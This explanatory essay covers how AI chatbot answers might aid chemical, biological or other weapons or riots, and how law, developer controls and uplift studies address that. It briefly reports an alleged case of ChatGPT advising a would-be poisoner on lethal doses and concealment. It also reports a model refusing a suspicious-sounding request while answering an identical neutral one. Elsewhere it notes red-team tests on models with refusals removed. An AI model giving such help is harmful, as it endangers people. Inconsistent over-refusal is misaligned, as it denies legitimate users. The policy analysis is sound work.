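# Regulating AI systems whose answers could help people build weapons or cause public disorder

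## What is information-providing AI, and how could its answers lead to harm?

Information-providing AI produces text, images or advice that affects the world only when a person acts on it. A familiar example is a chatbot that explains a chemical reaction to a student or drafts a letter for a clerk. At least 700 million people use the leading AI systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. Some of them ask about poisons, explosives or pathogens, and some want help bringing an angry crowd onto the street. Most have ordinary reasons, and regulators must decide what to do about the few who do not when the same answers serve both groups.

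### Models, chatbots and agents

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned the patterns of language, and many facts, from an enormous body of text. Nobody writes its answers in advance. During training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections (the weights) whenever its output is wrong. The resulting program can continue almost any text plausibly. Developers then train it further, partly on ratings from human reviewers, to answer questions helpfully and to refuse some requests. Refusals are therefore learned behavior, and the training that produces them is inexact.

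An AI model is one part of the product people use. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. The difference matters for regulation because some controls are built into the model and others into the product around it. Some developers publish a model's weights, its trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. People who download such an open-weight model get it without the developer's product around it.

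An AI agent goes beyond answering by pursuing a goal with little human involvement, using tools such as a web browser or control of a computer. For example, it can book a flight rather than just list the options. The same model can do both jobs, so "information-providing" describes how a system operates in a given setting and implies no limit on what its model could do elsewhere. *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs for Assisting CBRN Production* (Stewart, 2024) lists five ways a language model might help a weapon-maker: outlining a production process, giving technical assistance, writing simulation code, designing parts and sending those parts out for manufacture. Help of this kind can therefore go from answering to acting, as it does when the model sends out the parts. An autonomous weapon is even further from information-providing AI, since it selects and attacks targets without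 further human intervention once someone has activated it.

### From an answer to a weapon

Developers' safety testing concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Few if any of the people who know how to make a biological weapon would want to use one, and the worry is that AI could give those skills to people who would. *Dark Speculation* (2025) takes this argument from the analyst Holden Karnofsky. Such a gain is called uplift, meaning how much more a person achieves with the AI system than with the internet and other ordinary sources alone.

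Someone who intends harm must acquire knowledge, materials and skill, and then carry out the attack. Biologists divide this process into finer stages. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) describes an OpenAI evaluation of GPT-4 that covered ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The simpler division is enough to show where an AI system's answer could affect the outcome.

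A chatbot helps most directly by providing knowledge. It can gather information scattered over many papers, translate it and explain it to a beginner. How much this matters is disputed. Stewart thought that an outline of a production process was "probably available in books and on the web", that a model supplying one therefore added little, and that restricting such output would in most cases be disproportionate. The reply to him draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. This includes specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and general ideas. The paper also describes attention hazards, in which pointing to an especially potent option raises the risk even when every fact about it is public, because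 someone bent on harm faces a vast search through possible methods. A chatbot that narrows the options shortens that search.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) found no credible claim, as of August 2025, that a model had suggested a previously unknown route to a biological weapon. It described AI's role as making steps on known routes easier. However, Bengio and colleagues report that developers are now attaching chat interfaces to specialist biological and chemical design software, which lets people without training operate it. Nobody has good evidence yet on how much this adds to the risk.

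An AI system's answer can name an ingredient or suggest how to look for one, but it cannot supply a controlled precursor, a culture or a fermenter. The developers of Apertus, a family of medium-sized open-weight models, left biological and nuclear weapons out of their tests because home attackers would lack the specialized equipment for biological weapons and could hardly procure and assemble the components of nuclear ones. For the remaining weapon types, they tested versions of the model without its trained refusals. These produced realistic-looking recipes, but according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), none contained enough information to assemble a weapon at home or went beyond what was already on the web. This is the developers' assessment of their own model, which is weaker than frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

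The need for skill long seemed to be the strongest barrier. Much laboratory competence is tacit knowledge, the practical sense that people normally gain only through hours at the bench, and in early 2024 Stewart considered it an open question whether a language model could pass any of it on. Bengio and colleagues have since described a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, and systems that process video can comment on lab work as it happens. But diagnosing a failed experiment in writing is easier than carrying one out successfully, and experiments on how much novices gain from AI have found anything from no clear effect to a substantial one.

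An AI system's answers might improve the plan for an attack, but they can do little to help someone carry it out. The attacker still has to take the weapon to a place and release it without losing their nerve or attracting notice.

An attack needs all four, so help with one changes the outcome only if that one was stopping the person. The same chatbot can therefore matter little for a nerve agent attack and more for a household poisoning, where the means may already be in the bathroom cabinet, no skill is needed, and the person may lack only a single fact.

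### From an answer to disorder

Public disorder means riots and other collective violence or unrest, though legal definitions differ by country. It starts from a grievance, such as a factory closure or a police shooting. A chatbot does not cause these events, but it can give a false account of who was responsible, even when nobody intends harm. Language models still confidently give false information, including outdated information about events, so a user who asks what happened last night may get a wrong answer and pass it on.

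Someone then has to put the grievance into a message, and language models are best at producing messages. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated content can change beliefs in experiments as effectively as content written by people, and that real-world manipulation with AI has occurred but is not yet widespread. But changing an opinion in an experiment is far from causing violence. The message also needs an audience. A chatbot's answer reaches one person, who can spread it only with followers, a group chat or a platform whose ranking favors the post. The chatbot can write a version for every district and language, but it cannot provide the audience. Finally, enough people have to arrive at the same place at the same time. A model can draft the plan and the leaflet, but these tasks were never very hard without one.

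Bostrom's concept of information hazards works well for weapons but fits public disorder badly. He limited it to true information and excluded utterances that do harm by being orders, such as a dictator's command to invade. Much of what contributes to a riot falls outside the concept, because rumors are false and a call to gather outside a building is closer to an order than to a fact.

The two risks differ in other ways that shape regulation. CBRN attacks could be extremely severe, but they are so rare that there is almost no record from which to estimate AI's contribution. Researchers have to rely on harmless stand-in tasks instead, partly because they fear that a realistic study would breach weapons treaties or make dangerous information public. Disorder is common and most episodes are small by comparison, but it is hard to tell what one more message contributed among thousands.

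Restrictions meant to prevent public disorder may also affect more lawful users than restrictions on weapons information. Withholding the details of enhancing a pathogen inconveniences a limited number of specialists, while refusing to write an angry leaflet about the police or help organize a march denies people help that a great many of them may lawfully want. The content that precedes a riot is mostly ordinary political speech, and the same leaflet can precede a peaceful protest.

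### Three people ask about a poison

Suppose a pharmacology student, a doctor whose patient has swallowed an unknown number of tablets, and someone who wants to kill a relative all ask a chatbot, in the same words, how much of a certain medicine would kill an adult. Toxicology is dual-use information, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes, and the user's purpose can't be determined from this question. A rule based only on the question's wording must treat all three people alike, so the chatbot would either give the information to the would-be poisoner or withhold it from the doctor.

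A 20-year-old woman in Seoul who received a life sentence for killing two men with drugged drinks in motels had asked ChatGPT about the lethality of drugs, according to *“수면제로 사람이 죽나”…챗GPT에 남은 ‘모텔 살인’ 김소영 속내* (Na, 2026). TRT Haber's *Güney Kore'de ChatGPT ile planlanan çifte cinayet*, which relays the Korea Herald, reports that she asked what happens when someone takes sleeping pills with alcohol, how dangerous that is and whether it could be fatal. A nurse or a worried parent might use the same words. Investigators read the chats as proof of intent, but they already knew that two men were dead. After seeing the chats, they chose a murder charge over the lesser one of causing death by injury, according to Sud.ua's *У Південній Кореї історію чатів із ШІ використовують як доказ злочинного наміру*, which cites the Straits Times.

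Some people reveal harmful intent through the questions they ask. Lee (2026), in *“챗GPT가 독살 도왔다”…오픈AI 피소*, describes an unproven allegation, made in a lawsuit against OpenAI, that ChatGPT told a woman who planned to poison her husband about lethal doses and ways to hide the crime. A question about hiding a crime has few innocent explanations, while most questions about doses have many.

Even so, wording is a poor guide to intent. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a paper from OpenAI, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked the o3 model for exactly the same technical information about pyrotechnics in two ways. The model answered the neutral version in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. They proposed judging the answer instead of the asker, based on whether it would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". Under that approach, the student, the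 doctor and the poisoner would all receive the same general reply, without operational detail. The model still refuses outright when it cannot safely meet even part of a request, or when the asker declares a wish to do harm. This helps, but the doctor gets less than she needs, and *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a set of tests on dual-use prompts, warns against assuming that a more abstract answer is a safe one.

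Anthropic draws the line by severity. The constitution it wrote for its model Claude rules out real help toward mass-casualty weapons even when the person asking probably has a legitimate reason, such as vaccine research. The same document counts poor answers to medical questions, out of excessive caution, as a failure. The two instructions are consistent, as a rough inequality makes plain. Answering is worthwhile when

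(1 − p) × B > p × U × H

where p is the probability that the asker intends harm, B the benefit to a legitimate asker, U the added chance of harm that the answer brings, and H the size of that harm. For the medicine, U is small because textbooks hold the figure, and H is one life or a few. If H is 10,000 times larger, as it might be for a pathogen, then a p 10,000 times smaller carries the same weight, and the convenience of many honest researchers may not outweigh it. Reasonable people still disagree about particular questions because nobody can read p off the text and U is hard to measure.

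### Where control can act

Controls can be applied at five points between the development of a model and an attack. The developer or the company that runs the service is responsible for three of these, one concerns the person asking, and one is outside AI.

| Point | What happens there | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer leaves dangerous material out, for example some virology papers | Filtering at this scale is costly and makes errors; it works better for broad fields than for narrow behaviors |
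| Model | Further training instills refusals or suppresses particular abilities | Determined users still find ways around refusals |
| Service | Classifiers, separate programs that screen requests or answers, flag or block dangerous ones | Developers must first collect examples of what to block, and mistakes fall on legitimate users |
| User | The company watches for patterns of misuse, closes accounts or gives vetted researchers wider access | Some misuse is hard to detect, and enforcement can hinder safety research |
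| Physical materials | Suppliers screen orders, as DNA-synthesis firms can do for dangerous sequences | Screening does nothing about household substances |

Not every point of control is available in every case. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer uses no online service or account and can remove the model's trained refusals, so only the training data and the physical materials can still be controlled. Controls on materials don't apply to public disorder, because a leaflet needs no controlled supplies. The nearest equivalent is the social media platform or messaging service that carries the message to its audience, and the company that runs it may have no connection to the chatbot's developer.

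## Do rules on autonomous weapons cover AI that only gives information?

Military rules on autonomy do not cover a chatbot that explains how a weapon works. They govern machines that apply force, and a chatbot's answer involves no force unless someone acts on it. Other international law comes closer to covering such a chatbot, because the treaties on biological and chemical weapons forbid states to help others obtain these weapons, and a UN Security Council resolution requires every state to outlaw that help. A few kinds of system are hard to classify under either body of law, such as software that recommends targets to a commander, or an AI agent that runs laboratory robots or breaks into computers.

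### What the military rules regulate

The most widely quoted definition comes from the US Department of Defense. Its Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). To engage a target is to attack it. A weapon that can select and attack targets on its own counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and able to stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has chosen.

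The Israeli Harpy, a drone that from the early 1990s could find and destroy enemy radars by itself, was arguably autonomous in this sense, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A drone that an operator sends against a particular formation of tanks would be semi-autonomous, although the Pentagon has not made clear how tightly bounded such a group must be.

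The U.S. Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced a 2012 version and requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The armed forces must test the weapons under realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt. A weapon that cannot finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or get further input from its operator. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. The Department exempts some defensive systems from this review, such as operator-supervised systems that intercept sudden barrages aimed at crewed ships.

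These internal instructions bind only the Department, though they also affect its suppliers through its purchasing. In a June 2026 memorandum, the White House told the Department to review and update the directive within 90 days, so the 2023 wording may soon change.

"Appropriate" human judgment has no agreed definition, and American officials have defended leaving it vague. Just Security cites a 2016 US statement to the United Nations that the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which the weapon operates. A crew defending a ship against missiles has seconds to decide, while officers planning a strike on a depot may have days. Many campaigners and governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which has no agreed definition either. Both phrases reflect the idea that a person should be able to foresee what an attack will do and answer for it afterward.

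### The Geneva talks and their 2026 outcome

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. It has 128 parties and works by consensus, so one objection can block a new rule. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has worked on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) for about a decade. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text*, described such a system as one or more weapons joined with "technological components" so that, together, they can identify, select and engage a target with no person intervening. States had argued over the word "identify". An earlier draft, quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, required only that the system select and engage. A system must perform every listed function to qualify,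 so adding "identify" narrows the definition.

The group changed the wording again in September 2026. According to an unofficial UN transcript, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that the new version is based on what a system is capable of doing. States had considered definitions based on a system's design purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. If personnel pick out a particular enemy formation and the weapon attacks that formation, the weapon may fall outside the description. If they give the weapon only a category of target and it works out which objects to hit, it falls inside.

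The experts adopted their final document by consensus on 4 September. A week later, In den Bosch presented it at a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Besides the characterization, the document affirms that international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) applies to these weapons, requires human judgment and control, and lists measures for reducing risk and assigning responsibility. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced deletions and "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new obligations and did not require constant human control.

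In its August *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, had endorsed the draft as a basis for negotiation but asked for two additions. The first was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and the second was a rule limiting all other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers is a lawful target only while it does so, and an autonomous weapon may strike it after it has gone back to carrying civilians.

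The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what should follow. Before it opened, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, counted more than 70 states that had said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' text. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. According to Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency that draws on Reuters, around 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach.

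The compromise gives the experts two years, until 2028, to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. According to the Turkish broadcaster A News, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and insisted that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had backed negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly a month earlier. That majority would have won a vote, but the decision required consensus.

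### A chatbot measured against the definition

A chatbot that explains in detail to a member of the public how nerve agents affect the body, or how a roadside bomb works, meets neither definition, because both require a weapon. Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems and excludes even unarmed platforms, such as surveillance drones with no munitions. The CCW draft requires one or more weapons integrated with the rest of the system. If the user later builds a bomb, the bomb and the chatbot are still not a single system, because the bomb would work the same way if its maker had learned from a library book.

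Chatbots fail the target selection criterion too, though less clearly. If someone asked a chatbot which part of a power grid is most fragile, the answer would come close to identifying a target. But the chatbot cannot engage that target, and a system must have every listed function to meet the definition.

The definition of an autonomous weapon also requires that no human intervene. A chatbot that only gives information does not meet this requirement, because a person must read its answer, decide what to do, obtain materials and act before an attack can happen. The military remedy of requiring human control would also not help. Human control guards against a machine attacking something nobody meant it to attack. A poisoner who consults a chatbot is already in full control, and the danger is what the poisoner intends, so requiring more human judgment would not reduce the risk.

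Finally, the directive covers the Pentagon and its personnel, and the CCW covers states and the conduct of armed conflict, whereas the person asking a chatbot is usually a civilian in a country at peace. Even when the ICRC considers the use of autonomous weapons in policing, it looks to human rights law rather than the law of war.

In den Bosch emphasizes capability, but the capability in question is that of the model and weapon together. A general-purpose model could in principle steer a weapon, but inside a phone app it has no weapon attached. If an arms company builds the same model into a drone's targeting software, it becomes one of the drone's technological components, and the drone as a whole can then meet the definition. In February 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out partly over the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

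### The military exclusion in civil AI law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, a civilian law, places duties on those who supply and use AI in the EU, including developers of general-purpose models. But Article 2(3) excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exclusion applies regardless of who carries out the activity, so it covers private contractors as well as armies. The article also excludes systems that are not on the EU market if their output is used in the EU only for those purposes.

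The scope of the exclusion depends largely on the word "exclusively". Recital 24 explains that a system sold for both military and civilian use stays within the Act. A system built for an army comes under the Act if somebody later uses it, even temporarily, for civilian, humanitarian or law-enforcement work. The Act therefore covers a chatbot on general sale even if soldiers use it, but not a chatbot supplied only to a defense ministry.

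The recital gives two reasons for the exclusion. National security remains the responsibility of each member state under the EU treaties, and public international law is the more appropriate framework for lethal force and military AI. The Geneva talks are trying to supply that law for armed drones, but they offer nothing specific on a military chatbot that answers soldiers' questions about explosives or ranks buildings for attack. Only the general law of armed conflict and each army's own policies cover such a chatbot. Europe therefore regulates the public chatbots that people tend to worry about but leaves a gap around military software that gives advice.

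South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also exempts AI used solely for national defense or national security, as specified by presidential decree. The Council of Europe's convention on AI does not cover national defense.

### Treaties against helping others obtain weapons

Older treaties on biological and chemical weapons deal more directly with chatbots' answers than rules on autonomous weapons do. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its parties to transfer biological weapons to "any recipient whatsoever". A separate clause of the same article forbids them to assist "any State, group of States or international organizations" in making or acquiring such weapons. Read literally, that clause does not cover help to a private person. The parties have narrowed this gap by declaring at their review conferences that the article covers recipients at the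 international, national and subnational levels. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, avoids the gap by forbidding states to assist "anyone", in any way.

Both treaties bind states, and a private company's chatbot does not ordinarily act for a state. The treaties therefore affect the company through the laws that each state must pass for people and firms under its jurisdiction.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What the state itself must not do | What the state must forbid private people to do |
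|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Its parties | Transfer the weapons to anyone, or assist other states or international organizations in acquiring them | Develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain them (Article IV, which does not mention assistance) |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Its parties | Assist, encourage or induce anyone to do what the treaty prohibits | Anything the treaty prohibits to the state, including assistance, with criminal penalties (Article VII) |
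| Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) | All states | Give any form of support to non-state actors seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Make, acquire, possess, transport, transfer or use these weapons, or assist or finance others who do |

Resolution 1540 has the widest reach because the Security Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which makes it binding even on states that have joined neither treaty. It defines a non-state actor as any individual or entity acting without a state's lawful authority, which can include a technology company. It does not cover guns, ordinary bombs or radiological weapons, such as a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. Neither the resolution nor the treaties concern public disorder.

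It is less clear whether a chatbot's answer counts as assistance. In ordinary language, teaching someone to make a weapon helps them make it, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's phrase "in any way" is broad enough to include instruction. But none of the three texts defines assistance or says what the helper must know. Offenses vary by country, but national criminal law usually requires knowledge or intent. A developer who releases a general chatbot typically knows nothing about the particular user and doesn't want the weapon built. An employee who read a request from a would-be attacker and deliberately overrode the model's refusal would be much more likely to meet that requirement.

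Resolution 1540 also requires export controls on related materials, a term that includes technology as well as equipment. States have long treated the transfer of technical know-how as an export. However, their rules generally exempt information already in the public domain, which is the source of much of a chatbot's knowledge. Export controls would therefore be more likely to apply to a chatbot trained on a company's confidential production data than to one trained on published textbooks.

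### Is existing law enough?

The case against separate rules for AI that only gives information rests on how broad existing law already is. A ban on assistance by any means covers a chatbot as well as a letter, phone call or manual. A new category would need a definition, and technology tends to outgrow definitions. The Pentagon, for example, is already struggling to fit AI agents into a scheme from 2012. Two overlapping rules would also let defendants argue that anything the newer one omits is permitted. And existing law applies today, whereas more than a decade of talks on autonomous weapons has yet to produce a binding rule. The United States and Russia similarly argue in Geneva that current humanitarian law is sufficient, ThePrint reports.

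The reply in the debate over autonomous weapons is that humanitarian law binds states and individuals, not machines, which can leave nobody accountable for what an autonomous system does. Chatbots raise a milder form of this problem. A model may give dangerous help in a conversation that no employee sees. The user who builds the weapon is liable, and so is anyone who knowingly helped, but the developer may fall into neither group. A general ban also doesn't specify what the developer should do beforehand, such as which abilities to test for, how strong the safeguards must be and whom to tell when they fail.

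The Chemical Weapons Convention itself supports this reply. Besides banning chemical weapons, it lists particular chemicals, requires states to declare certain plants and gives international inspectors the right to visit them. These measures take up legitimate manufacturers' time and money, but they are meant to detect preparations that a ban alone would punish only afterward.

Defenders of existing law can argue that inspectors cannot count the dangerous sentences a model might produce as they can count drums of a chemical, and that the Biological Weapons Convention has lasted half a century without an inspection system. They can add that Resolution 1540 already obliges states to adopt "appropriate effective" laws, so a government can require testing without a new treaty. This is a good argument against a new international prohibition, which would add little to what the law already forbids.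 It is weaker against precautionary duties for developers, because a national statute specifying what they must test before release is a separate rule, even if its authority comes from Resolution 1540.

### Systems on the boundary

**Advice to commanders.** Military decision-support software gives information to people who command weapons. In Gaza, Israel has used a program called The Gospel to combine surveillance data and preselect targets, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, 2025). Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare, but lawyers disagree about whether this includes such software. Some would include it when it is integral to military decision-making and makes humanitarian law harder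 to apply. Others consider it covered only where a state has chosen to extend its reviews that far. A non-binding political declaration that the United States launched in 2023 calls for legal review of military AI more broadly.

Speed is the best reason to treat this software more like a weapon. Reinhold and colleagues mention a US project that aimed to cut the time between detecting a target and firing from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. An officer with 20 seconds to accept a recommendation can formally refuse it but has little chance to check it. But commanders have always depended on maps, staff officers and intelligence reports, and a rule that classed every source of advice as a weapon would overwhelm the lawyers who review weapons. A sensible test would be whether the officer has enough time and independent information to disagree.

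US policy has not settled this question. According to Just Security, it is unclear where Directive 3000.09 would place AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If the software began launching attacks that a person only monitored, it would no longer be advising, and the software and weapon together would fit the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system.

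Some AI agents already run experiments as well as describe them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), describes scripts written by an OpenAI model that directed a liquid-handling robot to assemble DNA correctly in three validation experiments. Another system, BioMARS, generated protocols and carried out routine cell culture with a two-armed robot, with results comparable to manual work. Military autonomy rules don't apply to such agents, even though no person has to carry out each step, because a laboratory robot is not a weapon and does not attack anything.

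The Biological Weapons Convention fits better because its prohibition depends on purpose. It bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. The same procedure can therefore be lawful in a vaccine laboratory and prohibited elsewhere, whether a person or a robot carries it out. Responsibility falls most naturally on the person who set the task, though their purpose is harder to prove if they gave the AI agent only a broad goal and it chose the steps. Chan and colleagues stress that physical execution remains a substantial barrier in controlled laboratory studies, and somebody still has to own, stock and maintain the robot.

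**Cyberattacks.** An agent that breaks into computer networks behaves more like an autonomous weapon than any chatbot does. It can find, choose and attack a vulnerable machine without human approval for each step. But Directive 3000.09 expressly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities, and its 2012 version also excluded cyberspace systems. The CCW concerns conventional weapons, and states disagree about when malicious code counts as a weapon at all. In den Bosch described one part of the September characterization as based on a system's effects. That could support including code that causes physical destruction, but the code would still have to count as a weapon.

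If a criminal uses such an agent to attack a hospital, the military classification hardly matters, because ordinary computer-crime law applies to the person who launched it. A model that explains a software flaw to anyone who asks is harder to regulate, because the hospital's security staff need the same explanation to fix the flaw. If a user then gives that model network access and tells it to exploit the flaw, it is no longer only providing information, even though its developer may have changed nothing.

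## How much do AI answers help someone build a weapon?

AI systems have clearly helped novices with weapons-related tasks done on a computer. In one set of computer-based biology exercises, people with a language model were about four times as accurate as people with only the internet. In the one large trial where novices did laboratory work, the models made little difference, and too few people finished to tell whether there was even a small benefit. None of these experiments covers explosives or firearms, for which the evidence consists of a few criminal cases.

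### How researchers measure uplift

The cheapest method is a knowledge test, in which a developer compares a model's score on a fixed set of questions with that of human experts. On one such test, the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting, OpenAI's o3 beat most of the experts. Virologists answering questions in their own specialties averaged 22.1%, and Chan and colleagues report 43.8% for the leading model in the original study. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company released to vetted users in September.

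Developers can repeat such tests on every new model. Their weakness is that an expert wrote the questions, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it usefully and judge whether the reply makes sense. A high score can also overstate a model's ability. Anthropic plans to retire an automated test of DNA design because the grading may pass designs that would not work biologically and reject some that would.

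In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker using the model, often a version without its trained refusals, and rate how much it helped. Anthropic's scale runs from 0, for nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights that few experts could offer. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, and a 3 means it is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist. Red-teamers can discover dangers that nobody thought to write a question about. But if nobody does the same task without the model, the ratings depend on the experts' guesses about what they would have managed alone. Small panels can also disagree sharply. Two of the chemists who tested Mythos 5.1 found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and another gave it 0.

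Randomized trials measure uplift most directly. Researchers randomly assign people to use either the model and the internet or the internet alone, then compare the results. As a stand-in for building a weapon, participants either write plans for experts to grade, which doesn't show whether the plans would work, or do harmless laboratory work, which omits the steps specific to weapons. Trials also take months to run and publish, and developers have usually released a better model by then.

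The size of the uplift also depends on what the model is compared with. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, point out that Meta's safety framework counts existing AI, alongside textbooks and the internet, as part of the baseline. That makes sense for deciding whether one more release changes anything. But if each of five successive models makes a novice 15% more likely to succeed than the one before, together they roughly double the novice's original chances (1.15⁵ ≈ 2), even though no single release looks important.

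### The first studies

In a 2023 classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students within an hour got chatbots to name candidate pandemic pathogens and suggest ways of acquiring them. The exercise had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the chatbots helped the students more than a web search would have.

Two studies published in 2024 compared people who had access to a language model with people who did not. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had 15 teams plan biological attacks, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. Experts who judged the plans found no statistically significant difference in viability (p = 0.64). If the models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large nearly two times in three. OpenAI gave 50 experts and 50 students questions about creating a biological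 threat, and some of them could use GPT-4. Chan and colleagues describe the gain as mild at most and not statistically significant.

The design could not really support the reassurance many people took from these results. With 15 teams, only a very large effect would have stood out from the differences between teams. Both studies also used models from 2023.

A later trial by Anthropic had a different result. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven developers, groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, while the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans using a detailed rubric. Gupta and colleagues report that the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control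 group, and the group with the smaller Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. In groups this small, one or two unusually capable people can change the average a lot, and the grades are for plans that nobody carried out.

Around the same time, OpenAI warned that its upcoming models might provide "novice uplift", Fortune (2025) reported. Chan and colleagues describe the largest gain so far, from a 2026 experiment. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity.

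### The laboratory trial of 2025

All of these results concern what people can write down or work out on a computer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested what people can do in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a biology laboratory, where they attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that biologists use to carry genes into cells.

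Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without their usual safety classifiers. The other 76 could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked. Nobody received a protocol or any instruction on the equipment. Participants had to work out which materials they needed from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

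The preregistered main measure was completion of three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with either a large reduction or a large increase in success.

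The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, and a separate panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Both groups overestimated the novices. So few novices finished that, if the models had truly doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

The results on individual tasks were more favorable to AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The gap was wider, and significant, among people who attended nearly every session. When Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on all of them except the final step of DNA assembly.

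On that task, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and named wrong reagents. People with AI made their first requests for materials sooner than people without it, but both groups asked for the correct materials at about the same rate. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people without the models became more convinced that AI would have helped.

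After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers fitted a statistical model that pooled evidence from all the tasks. It estimates that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true effect is positive. Novices with AI might therefore be anywhere from about a quarter less likely to succeed to more than two and a half times as likely. "About 1.4 times" is a reasonable best guess for a single task, but quoting it without the interval overstates what the trial found. It is also a poor guide to a whole project, for which the model estimated 1.32 with a similarly wide interval.

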